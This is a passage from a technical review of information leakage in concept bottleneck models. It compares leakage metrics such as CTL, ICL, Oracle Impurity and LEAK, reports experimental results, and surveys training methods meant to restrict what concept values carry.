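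To show that such models are possible, Espinosa Zarlenga trained one with 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled units. An extra loss term penalised wrong answers after all the concepts were set to their true values, much as in Marcou and colleagues' model. Espinosa Zarlenga's model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model, and its answers improved when the concepts were corrected. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, about as many as two independent models with different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that, by the usual measures, the leaky model is no less interpretable than the independent one.

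These measures miss part of the critics' objection. The gain of 26 percentage points must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts, and comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much the 500 unlabelled units contribute in total. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but prefers a partial explanation of an accurate model to a much less accurate model. That preference is easier to defend when the extra information has its own units, because a developer can then display their total contribution beside those of the concepts. If the information is inside the value for tumour grade, the developer can't display its contribution separately.

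## Measuring the extra information

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, because it depends only on whether each concept value is above or below 0.5. The F1 score uses the same threshold and has the same weakness. The AUC depends on the order of the values, and in the two-concept data described earlier it distinguished a jointly trained model from a hard model of equal accuracy. But it only compares images that have the concept with images that lack it. If every image with the concept has a higher value than every image without it, the AUC is 1, whatever pattern exists within each group.

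Parisini and colleagues show the problem with pairs of models that have almost the same accuracy but respond differently when true values replace all the predicted concepts. They measure the response with

S_int = A_true − A_corrected

where A_corrected is the accuracy of the model's own head on the true concepts, and A_true is the accuracy of a head trained separately on them.

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | S_int |
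|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial numbers | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Artificial numbers | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| 2D shapes | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| 2D shapes | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Concept AUC does not distinguish the models within each pair either, and it is also 1.000 for both 3D-shape models. Part of the gap in the first pair may come from converting true labels into logits rather than from leakage, but this does not affect the third pair.

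S_int gives one number for a whole model, so it can't show which concept carries the extra information or what that information is about. A good response to corrections also doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues therefore propose two scores computed directly from the concept values.

### The two leakage scores

Both scores use entropy, which measures how uncertain a quantity is. For an answer y whose possible values have probabilities p,

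H(y) = −Σ p log₂ p

A yes/no answer that is yes half of the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is yes in 95% of cases, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, because guessing "yes" is nearly always right. For 200 equally common bird species, it is 7.6 bits. Mutual information, introduced earlier, is the reduction in entropy from knowing the concept value:

I(ĉ; y) = H(y) − H(y | ĉ)

Here H(y | ĉ) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the value.

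Even an ideal bone spur value contains information about the severity of arthritis, since bone spurs are a sign of it. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i therefore subtracts the information in the true concept:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

A score of 0.2 means the learned value removes an extra 20% of the uncertainty about the answer. If the learned value contains less information than the true concept, the network has learned the concept poorly, and the score is zero.

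The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to a pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The interconcept score is positive when the learned values of two concepts are more closely related than the true concepts are. A model's overall scores are averages, taken over concepts for the first score and over pairs of concepts for the interconcept score. Moreau and colleagues use both scores but divide both terms of the interconcept score by the entropies of the predicted values, so interconcept figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

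A small example shows how the first score works. Suppose a concept and a yes/no answer are unrelated, each is positive half of the time, and the network has learned these values:

| Concept | Answer | Share of images | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 25% | 0.9 |
| Present | No | 25% | 0.9 |
| Absent | Yes | 25% | 0.3 |
| Absent | No | 25% | 0.1 |

The true concept contains no information about the answer, so I(c; y) = 0. The learned value gives the answer away when the concept is absent and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty when it is present. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so I(ĉ; y) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and

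CTL = (0.5 − 0)/1 = 0.5

Concept accuracy is 100% and concept AUC is 1. A head given the learned value can reach 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for a head given the true concept.

If the values for absent concepts were 0.11 and 0.10 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, the score would still be 0.5, because mutual information depends on whether the values differ between the two answers, not on the size of the difference. A person looking at the concept list would consider the difference negligible, but a head with large enough weights could use it.

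A score of zero doesn't prove that a value is clean, because the score measures a net change. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ)

The first term on the right is the information about the answer that the learned value adds to the true concept. The second is the information about the answer in the true concept that the learned value has lost. In the example, nothing is lost because the value always reveals whether the concept is present. But a network that makes many mistakes on a useful concept can lose as much information as it adds, giving a score of zero despite the leakage.

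### Testing the scores

Parisini and colleagues estimate entropy and mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points. These estimates have a margin of error, so the researchers conclude that one model leaks more than another only if at least one of its two scores is clearly higher and the other is not clearly lower. By this rule, the scores correctly ranked all three pairs in the table above. Scores for individual concepts also showed that leakage was uneven. In the pair trained on 2D shapes, one of the five concepts leaked about equally in both models, while others leaked more in one model than in the other.

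Parisini and colleagues then checked that the scores were close to zero for independently trained models with hard values, which they regard as free of leakage. They also trained at least 60 joint models in each of eight data settings, with a wide range of concept weights, and correlated each score with S_int. The table shows the correlations, including, in the last column, those for the Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure explained in the next part of this comparison.

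| Data | Concepts-task | Interconcept | Oracle Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Numbers, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 2D shapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 2D shapes, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
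| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

In every setting, the concepts-task score had a statistically significant correlation with S_int and outperformed the older measure. The interconcept score outperformed the older measure in only five of the eight settings, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores do so systematically.

A correlation of 0.49 means the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in S_int, and a correlation of 0.84 means it accounts for about 70%. These correlations come partly from the experimental design. The concept weight λ varied by a factor of at least 1,000, or 100 if only trials with weights from 0.1 to 10 are counted. Low weights make both leakage and responses to corrections worse, so any quantity that falls as λ rises would correlate with S_int to some extent. The matched pairs are better evidence,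 particularly the first, in which both models have the same λ.

The scores can also help a developer choose λ, because leakage, after levelling off above zero, sometimes increased again at very high weights. Some models trained on the 3D shapes ended up with leakage far above their minimum. On the artificial numbers, only three of five training runs reached 90% answer accuracy at weights of 10, 20 and 50. Developers can also use the scores to check a training method for side effects. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains sets of similarly accurate models to differ in their concept predictions. It used both scores on animal photographs to check whether the models achieved this by leaking more, and found no increase in leakage.

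### Other measures of leakage

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) introduced the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which measures how well the learned value of one concept predicts the true labels of the others. For every ordered pair of concepts, a small network learns to predict concept j from the learned value of concept i. With 112 bird concepts, this takes 12,432 networks. The AUCs form a matrix π(ĉ, c), and repeating the procedure with true concepts as inputs gives a second matrix π(c, c). For k concepts, the score is

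OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. If there are many concepts, and each learned value predicts every other concept with an AUC 0.25 higher than the true value of its own concept does, the score is about 0.5.

Parisini and colleagues found that this score was well above zero for hard models, and about as high as for models with substantial leakage. This is probably because the formula squares each difference, so random variation between the small networks adds to the score instead of cancelling out. Squaring also means that the score rises when a learned value predicts another concept less well than it should. Repeated measurements of the same model varied so much that they usually could not establish which of two models leaked more.

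The Niche Impurity Score, from the same 2023 paper, tests whether groups of learned values can jointly predict a concept they are not supposed to represent. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, the score was high even for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* still relies on these two impurity scores to claim that it reduces leakage, so that claim is less certain. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) adds that neither score detects when a network predicts a concept from the wrong part of an image, because both compare only predictions and labels.

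Makonnen and colleagues estimate the quantity introduced earlier, I(y; ĉ | c), for all the concepts together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and learned concepts together. The difference between their average cross-entropy losses estimates the leakage. In the four-row example above, the lowest possible losses are 0.693 and 0.347 nats. The difference of 0.347 nats equals half a bit, the same result as before.

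Measuring all the concepts together can reveal leakage that the scores for single concepts and pairs miss. Suppose a network slightly raises the first concept value in a random half of the images, and raises the second so that exactly one of the two is raised when the answer is yes, and both or neither when it is no. If the answer is yes half of the time, neither value alone reveals anything about it, and the two values are unrelated. Both of Parisini and colleagues' scores are then zero, although the two values together determine the answer.

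Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the concept values. When they reduced that information, the estimates generally fell. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, gave the most reliable results. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, the measured leakage fell as λ rose. The researchers did not test the measure on real data. It could not detect any leakage on the usual bird labels, because the true concepts already determine the species.

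Debole and colleagues test whether learned concept values predict the answer better than the true values do. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. They then train a pair of linear classifiers on the first concept, another pair on the first two concepts, and so on. One classifier in each pair uses the true values and the other uses the learned ones. If the learned values of weakly related concepts predict the answer well, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. The final score, LEAK, averages the learned values' advantage in F1 score over all steps, counts any disadvantage as zero, and rescales the result to a maximum of 1.

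The table gives LEAK and then the Oracle Impurity Score for models trained on human labels and on labels from vision-language models. Debole and colleagues calculate the impurity score slightly differently from Parisini and colleagues, so the two sets of scores should not be compared.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes3D | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or known values | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.41 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.09 |
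| CLIP scores, used directly | 0.81 / 0.15 | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.15 |
| CLIP scores, as training targets | 0.64 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.17 | 0.01 / 0.16 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.06 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.99 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.15 |

The two measures often give conflicting results. On birds, the model trained on human labels has the highest LEAK score but the lowest impurity score. A low LEAK score can also mean that the concept values contain little useful information of any kind. The Grounding DINO model scored only 0.06 on Shapes3D, where its final predictions were close to random. Because the classifiers are linear, they can miss information that a more flexible head could use.

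The results at each step are more informative than their average. When predicting gender from faces, the ordinary model and the one using CLIP scores directly had almost the same LEAK score. But a few concepts, mainly "big lips" and "bald", accounted for most of the leakage in the ordinary model, while every concept contributed a little in the CLIP model.

### Leakage in concept embedding models

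The outcome head of a concept embedding model reads a vector for each concept, so a score calculated from the concept probabilities would miss most of what the head receives. Parisini and colleagues could not simply put the vectors into their formulas. Estimates of mutual information have errors that depend on the number of dimensions, which makes it unsafe to subtract an estimate for a yes/no label from one for a 16-number vector. They therefore left out the subtraction and measured the average share of the answer's entropy that each vector removes:

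(1/k) Σᵢ I(vᵢ; y) / H(y)

This quantity includes information that the concept legitimately provides, so a positive value alone isn't evidence of leakage. Comparing models gives better evidence. Answer accuracy was higher in models whose vectors contained more information about the answer, but it was unrelated to concept accuracy. Parisini and colleagues also point to the original experiments on embedding models, in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left answer accuracy essentially unchanged. They conclude that these models succeed largely because of leaked information.

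In embedding models, raising λ or the rate of random interventions made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the other concepts. No setting increased the information about a vector's own concept without also increasing the information about the others. Some of this increase is legitimate where the true concepts are correlated, but the vectors also clustered by other concepts in data where the concepts were unrelated. High concept accuracy therefore tended to accompany more leakage between concepts.

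### A low score from a model that bypasses its concepts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from artificial data with a known rule connecting concepts to answers. One task is to classify pictures of fictional robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from their body parts. The rule depends partly on whether the feet are pointy or flat. In one version, the concept list instead names six foot types from the training data, and 40% of the test robots have feet of other types. The researchers calculated Parisini and colleagues' scores for four designs, training each once.

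| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic embeddings | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model, which learns how well an image, a set of concepts and an answer fit together, appears almost free of leakage. But until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concept values do not need to carry extra information. A list of these concepts would be an unfaithful explanation even if every value were free of leakage. Leakage scores measure only what the concept values contain, so a developer also needs evidence that the prediction depends on those values.

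Skirzyński and colleagues provide such evidence by "correcting" a model with its own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding does not change which concepts the model predicts to be present, so a model that uses only the presence or absence of concepts should give the same answers. On the robots selected for correction, accuracy did not change for the ordinary chain, but it fell by 6.0 percentage points for the energy-based model, 17.7 for the probabilistic one and 18.0 for concept embeddings. The ordinary chain passed the test despite having a higher leakage score than the energy-based model, which failed. The chain's head had learned from true concept values, and the result suggests that it did not use the extra information.

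The test requires only the correct answers, not concept labels. It doesn't show whether a drop comes from leakage, from a side channel or from the way the program inserts a correction. When CLIP supplied the concept labels, the energy-based model dropped 44.5 points and an ordinary chain dropped 11.3. The chain's correction used the percentile rule, which may account for some of its drop.

Information can also be present in a form that the head barely uses. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pointy and flat feet from the embedding model's vectors. When they trained and tested it on robots with unfamiliar foot types, it was right at least 99% of the time. When they trained it on familiar types and tested it on unfamiliar ones, its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% across four versions of the model. The vectors contained the missing concept, but the model's own head was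 trained only on the familiar types and made little use of it. Espinosa Zarlenga similarly argues that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee that a model responds well to corrections, because the response also depends on how the head has learned to use those values.

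## Training methods that restrict what concepts carry

Raising the concept weight reduces leakage only to a certain level, and few developers can label every property relevant to the answer. Researchers have therefore tried to keep information other than the named concepts out of the final prediction, either by changing what the outcome head receives or by adding a penalty to the loss. If the named concepts are not enough for the task, a method that works should make the model less accurate, because it removes information the model was using.

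### Hard values and dependent concepts

The simplest remedy is to give the outcome head only zeros and ones, which erases small differences between soft values. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested two models that do this. The first, an ordinary hard model, trains the concept predictor and the outcome head independently. To make a prediction, it samples 200 sets of yes/no concepts from the predicted probabilities, runs the head on each set and averages the results. Suppose a bone spur has a probability of 0.3, and the head gives severe arthritis a probability of 0.9 with a spur and 0.2 without one. The average is about 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The prediction still varies with the concept probability, but the head was trained only on true concepts, so it has not learned to use extra information encoded in the probabilities.

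Hard models are often less accurate than soft ones. Havasi and colleagues give two reasons. The concept set may be incomplete, and the model predicts each concept separately. If an animal classifier is undecided between fur and scales and gives each a probability of 0.5, separate draws produce an animal with both a quarter of the time and one with neither another quarter of the time. Their autoregressive model avoids this by predicting the concepts in a fixed order, each from the input and the concepts already drawn:

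p(c₁, …, cₖ | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

Once it has drawn "fur", the model can give "scales" a probability near zero.

Havasi and colleagues tested the models on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever" that the researchers derived from vital signs. The table gives percentages. A case counts towards concept accuracy only if the model gets every concept right.

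| Model | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 | 38.7 | 45.9 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

The autoregressive model has the most accurate concepts on both datasets, and its answers are about as accurate as those of the best soft models. But the bird results don't isolate the effect of leakage. The soft independent model gets all the concepts right in 48.1% of cases, and the hard model in 68.0%. Leakage cannot explain this gap, because the soft independent model also trains its concept predictor without the answer loss. A more likely cause is that the hard model had 150 passes through the training data, while the soft independent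 model had 60. On the hospital data, where both had 20 passes, their concept accuracy was identical.

The autoregressive model's two figures for the bird data are also nearly equal, probably because the concept labels are set per species, so getting all 112 concepts right is almost the same task as naming the bird.

Correcting concepts improved the hard models' answers but quickly reduced the accuracy of the soft joint and sequential models. In the autoregressive model, a correction can also change concepts earlier in the order, because the program gives more weight to the draws, out of 200, in which the corrected value was probable.

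These gains take much more computation. Havasi and colleagues report that training the autoregressive bird model took about 4.6 hours, compared with about 2.1 for the ordinary hard model. On the hospital data, training the autoregressive model took about 58 minutes instead of about nine.

Hard values also discard the network's uncertainty about a concept, even when that uncertainty would help predict the answer. Lockhart and colleagues made a dataset in which the answer depends on this uncertainty. The input shows clearly whether the concept is present when the answer is yes, but not when it is no. A model with hard values was right 51.9% of the time. They then used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction many times with random units switched off. Rounding each concept prediction and then averaging the results raised accuracy to 95.2%. On the four clusters described earlier, where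 soft values had leaked, the same method stayed at chance (49.7%). Averaging without rounding first gave 83.7% there, which indicates that the leak had returned.

In the dataset with the uncertain inputs, the true concept carries no information about the answer, so the jump to 95.2% counts as leakage under Makonnen and colleagues' definition. Lockhart and colleagues regard it as legitimate. Their view is reasonable from the standpoint of someone reading the explanation, because a value near 0.5 still means, as the reader would expect, that the input doesn't settle whether the concept is present.

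Another option is to give no explanation when the model is unsure of the concepts. In *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022) train the concept network to predict the answer directly as well. If no concept has a probability of at least 0.75, the model uses the direct answer and shows no concepts.

### Learning which concepts vary together

In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) model the connections between concepts without predicting them one after another. Their model draws the concept logits from a joint normal distribution, as Marcou and colleagues' later model does, but has no unlabelled units. It converts the logits into probabilities, then samples hard concepts from them for a linear head. An approximation lets gradients pass through the sampling step, so the concept predictor and the head can be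 trained jointly.

When a user corrects concept i, the average logit of every other concept j changes according to the standard formula for normal distributions:

new μⱼ = μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ) · (ηᵢ − μᵢ)

Here μ is an average logit before the correction, Σⱼᵢ is the covariance of the two concepts, Σᵢᵢ is the variance of concept i, and ηᵢ is its corrected logit. Suppose a bird's main colour is yellow, but the model's average logits are −1 for "mainly yellow" and −0.5 for "yellow crown". Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8.

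The usual percentile rule could fail here. If a logit were already beyond the chosen percentile, a correction would move it in the wrong direction, and the error would spread to the other concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the most favourable logit within a 99% confidence region. For a single concept, this logit is 2.58 standard deviations from the average, so the logit for "mainly yellow" rises to 1.58. The logit for "yellow crown" rises by 0.8 × 2.58 to about 1.56, which raises its probability from 0.38 to 0.83. The head receives a 1 for the colour the user corrected.

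Before any corrections, the stochastic model identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary hard model and 69.2% for an autoregressive one. Its accuracy improved faster as users corrected concepts, although the autoregressive model caught up when nearly all the concepts had their true values. The stochastic model took no longer to make predictions than the ordinary hard model, while the autoregressive model took 15 times as long. The stochastic model also improved more with corrections than a concept embedding model, but the researchers had trained the embedding model without its usual random interventions.

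A user can also use the model's uncertainty to choose which concept to check first. In some tasks, the order greatly affects how many corrections are needed. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites a selection policy that halved the final prediction error after an average of 12 corrections, compared with 43 for random selection.

A mistaken correction also spreads to other concepts, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave users' errors to future work. The covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts, from about 6,300 distinct entries for 112 concepts to about 398,000 for the 892 concepts in their largest test. The covariance does not stop leakage, since only the hard concept values limit what reaches the head.

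### Penalising what the label cannot predict

The Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model keeps a continuous value for each concept but trains it to depend only on the concept's label. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the training objective has three parts. Written as a loss to minimise, with λ as the concept weight, it is

L = L_y + λ Σⱼ L_c,ⱼ + γ Σⱼ D_KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

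The first two terms are the answer loss and the concept loss of ordinary joint training. The third compares two distributions for the value zⱼ of concept j, the one the network produces from the input x and the one predicted from the label cⱼ alone. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far apart they are. It is zero if the input adds no information about zⱼ once the label is known, and the weight γ sets how heavily any difference counts.

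For yes/no concepts, the method is simpler than the formula suggests. The label predicts a value of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. During training, the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the network's output. Both distributions are then normal with the same variance, and the penalty for each concept becomes

γ · (network's output − target)² / 2

In the earlier example, the two knees without bone spurs had logits of −1.45 and −5, and the head used the gap to tell which knee had severe arthritis. With γ = 1, the penalty is 1.20 for the first knee and 2.00 for the second, and both penalties shrink as the logits approach −3. The noise makes smaller gaps hard for the head to use.

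The penalty cannot make all values for one label identical if the image is ambiguous. When the network can only tell that a concept is present with probability p, the squared penalty is smallest at a value of 3(2p − 1). A half-hidden beak with p = 0.6 would get 0.6, while a clearly visible one would get nearly 3, so the value would still carry some information about how visible the beak is.

The paper tested the method by leaving out some properties that would help with the task and measuring how much information about them remained in the concept layer. The score for this leftover information is the share of the uncertainty about these properties that the layer removes, beyond what the true concepts already explain. On MPI3D, the task is to name an object's shape, and the concepts are other properties of the scene. On CUB, the concepts came from 12 randomly chosen groups of attributes, and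 the other 15 groups were left out. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the model had 64 of 143 concepts. The table gives answer accuracy and then leftover information, both in per cent.

| Model | MPI3D | CUB birds | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100.0 / 35.0 | 77.4 / 3.8 | 72.1 / 19.8 |
| Ordinary joint model | 99.9 / 28.1 | 77.6 / 3.8 | 73.8 / 18.5 |
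| Concept embeddings | 100.0 / 43.2 | 77.5 / 3.9 | 73.1 / 27.2 |
| Autoregressive, hard values | 24.2 / 28.2 | 75.5 / 3.9 | 68.9 / 18.2 |
| Stochastic, hard values | 24.2 / 24.3 | 73.5 / 3.6 | 62.3 / 18.3 |
| Minimal, low γ | 92.7 / 10.7 | 78.3 / 3.4 | 72.4 / 18.0 |
| Minimal, medium γ | 46.0 / 6.7 | 77.4 / 2.8 | 70.8 / 18.1 |
| Minimal, high γ | 24.9 / 0.0 | 73.5 / 2.4 | 70.5 / 17.6 |

On MPI3D, the ordinary joint model predicted the shape correctly 99.9% of the time. Three different restrictions each reduced accuracy to between 24% and 25%, which suggests that this is roughly the accuracy possible from the concepts alone. About 75 percentage points of the ordinary model's accuracy therefore came from information outside its concepts. Every model predicted the MPI3D concepts with 100% accuracy, so a developer could not have detected the problem from the usual concept scores.

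The two models with hard values have low accuracy on MPI3D even though their leftover information is about as high as the ordinary model's. The paper measured that information in the logits, before the step that turns them into zeros and ones. The head cannot use most of it, but a user who looks at the probabilities still sees values that contain information beyond the named concepts. The minimal model removes leftover information from the values themselves.

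A small amount of leftover information can be enough to solve the task. On Shapes3D, the minimal model with a low γ had 2.5% left, yet it answered every question correctly. With a high γ, nothing measurable was left, and accuracy was 30.1%. A low leftover score therefore doesn't prove that the answers depend on the concepts.

The strictest setting lowered performance much less on the birds, where accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% and concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. The 12 groups of species-level attributes probably narrow down the species so far that the model needs little else. The drop in leftover information from 3.8% to 2.4% is uncertain, because each figure has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.3 points but removed very little of the information it targeted. The paper acknowledges that complete removal is difficult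 for images that vary a lot.

Choosing γ is also difficult because a developer rarely has labels for the omitted properties. The paper suggests using the Oracle Impurity Score as a substitute. The score's rank correlation with the leftover information ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across five datasets. However, Parisini and colleagues found the score too noisy to compare individual models reliably.

### Penalising all information about the input

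*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises everything the concept values reveal about the input. With X as the input, Z as the network's internal features, C as the concept values and Y as the answer, training aims to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

The first term rewards features that determine the concepts well, the second rewards concept values that predict the answer, and the third penalises information the concepts carry about the input. The paper derives two versions of the loss. One estimates I(X; C) explicitly, and the other uses simpler entropy terms instead. A developer can add either version to an existing concept model.

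The objective is poorly suited to removing leakage about the answer because it rewards concept values that carry such information. In the tumour example, the trace of metastases in the value for "high grade" increases I(X; C), which is penalised, but it also increases I(C; Y), which is rewarded, so training can favour keeping it. The penalty has no offsetting reward only for information that helps predict neither the concepts nor the answer. The minimal model also has an answer loss, but its penalty applies to all information except information about the concept.

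The reported results are consistent with this reading, since the method usually raised accuracy. On the bird images, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% for the jointly trained soft model and from 64.4% to 69.1% for an independently trained hard model. On aPY, another collection of object images, the soft joint model rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a standard network. On animal photographs, the change ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3, depending on the model. The gains are plausible because penalties of this kind often help a network generalise, but one would not expect them from a method that removes useful outside information.

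The paper's own measurements raise further doubts about the mechanism. The concept values in ordinary concept bottleneck models contained less information about the input than those in the penalised versions. The researchers say that ordinary models "over-compress" and lose useful features, while the penalised ones keep what predicts the answer. They tested six settings of β with inconclusive results, so they used 0.5 throughout. If neither the amount of information nor the effect of the penalty's strength matches the theory, the improvement may come from another effect of the added terms.

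With the penalty, the soft joint model's Oracle Impurity Score on birds, a measure of leakage, fell from 4.69 to 2.00 on the paper's scale. With the more predictive half of the concepts removed, it fell from 16.29 to 13.23. The independent hard model's score changed from 3.77 to 3.58, well within the variation between runs. Tests in which the researchers corrected concepts gave stronger evidence that the penalty helps. Averaged over increasing numbers of corrected concept groups, the soft joint model's accuracy was 65.6% with the entropy version of the penalty and 54.4% without it. When the researchers replaced 64 of the bird concepts with random ones, the penalised model lost its advantage, scoring 30.5% against 32.1% without the penalty. The paper suggests using this sensitivity to compare the quality of two concept sets.

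### Training directly against a leakage score

Moreau and colleagues add Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task score to the loss. To find out which concepts leak, they first took a jointly trained model that classified news articles with pictures and sorted its concepts into three groups by prediction error. The poorly predicted concepts leaked significantly more about the answer than the other two groups did. Concepts that leaked more also shared more information with other concepts.

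Moreau and colleagues took this association as a reason to improve concept prediction and reduce leakage together. The causation could also run the other way, with leakage increasing prediction error by pulling a concept's predicted value away from its label. Their method, f-CBM, changes two parts of the model, and they tested each change separately.

One change is an extra loss for each concept:

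L_leak = [ (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y) ]²

To calculate gradients, the program estimates the information from smooth density curves fitted to the concept values. Because the loss squares the difference, it also penalizes a value that contains less information about the answer than the true concept does. The weight of this loss grows from zero during training so that the network can learn the concepts first.

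The other change replaces the linear head with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and class and sums the results. This is meant to remove one cause of leakage, a linear head that fits the task badly. Bénard and colleagues' tree-based heads have the same additive form.

On the news articles, the curved head reduced the concept error from 0.220 to 0.107 and the leakage score from 0.208 to 0.145, with almost no change in accuracy. The leakage loss reduced the score by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the loss doesn't target it.

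Early in training, the values for "athletic performance" were highest for sports articles, as they should be, but they also differed between articles on food, music and technology, to which the concept has little relevance. By the end of training, the values for these three topics were nearly the same.

The table compares f-CBM with an independently trained model and with CT-CBM. CT-CBM selects concepts that are useful and easy to detect, and it uses a side channel only during training. Each cell gives answer accuracy in per cent, followed by the concepts-task leakage score.

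| Data and model size | Standard network | Independent | CT-CBM | f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, smaller | 90.6 | 86.6 / 0.028 | 91.0 / 0.244 | 90.6 / 0.005 |
| Birds, smaller | 91.3 | 66.2 / 0.032 | 70.2 / 0.029 | 79.3 / 0.026 |
| Birds, larger | 95.8 | 72.3 / 0.025 | 77.8 / 0.065 | 85.3 / 0.045 |

On AG News, f-CBM was as accurate as the standard network and had a very low leakage score. In the bird test, it was much more accurate than the other concept models but more than ten points less accurate than the standard network, and the larger version leaked more than the independent model. This test used only 15 of the 200 species, and every model also received a written description generated from the bird's attributes, so part of the input already contained the concepts in words.

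A model trained on a score usually does well on it, so the low figures are weaker evidence than they would be for another method. The loss also treats each concept separately, so it could miss information that two values carry only in combination. Replacing predicted concept values with true ones provides a separate check. On the news articles with pictures, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept improving as Moreau and colleagues replaced more values. The independent model improved at first and then declined slightly, while CT-CBM got worse.

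### The case for leakage, and where it fails

The methods above all try to remove outside information. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes three objections that critics make to leakage, and disputes the first two. The objections are that leakage spoils corrections, that it makes a model uninterpretable, and that it is unsafe.

The evidence on corrections mostly supports Espinosa Zarlenga's position. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, concept embeddings and models with a small side channel responded to corrections about as well as, or better than, an independently trained model. Other leaky models, including joint models that pass logits to the head and models with 500 unlabelled units, hardly responded. Adding the loss for wrong answers after full correction made these models respond too. For a concept embedding model, the extra loss lengthened training by about 10%.

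A short derivation shows why that loss preserves outside information. Suppose that, after every correction, the concept layer consists of the true concepts C and a remainder R that the corrections leave alone. The lowest cross-entropy that any head can reach is then

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

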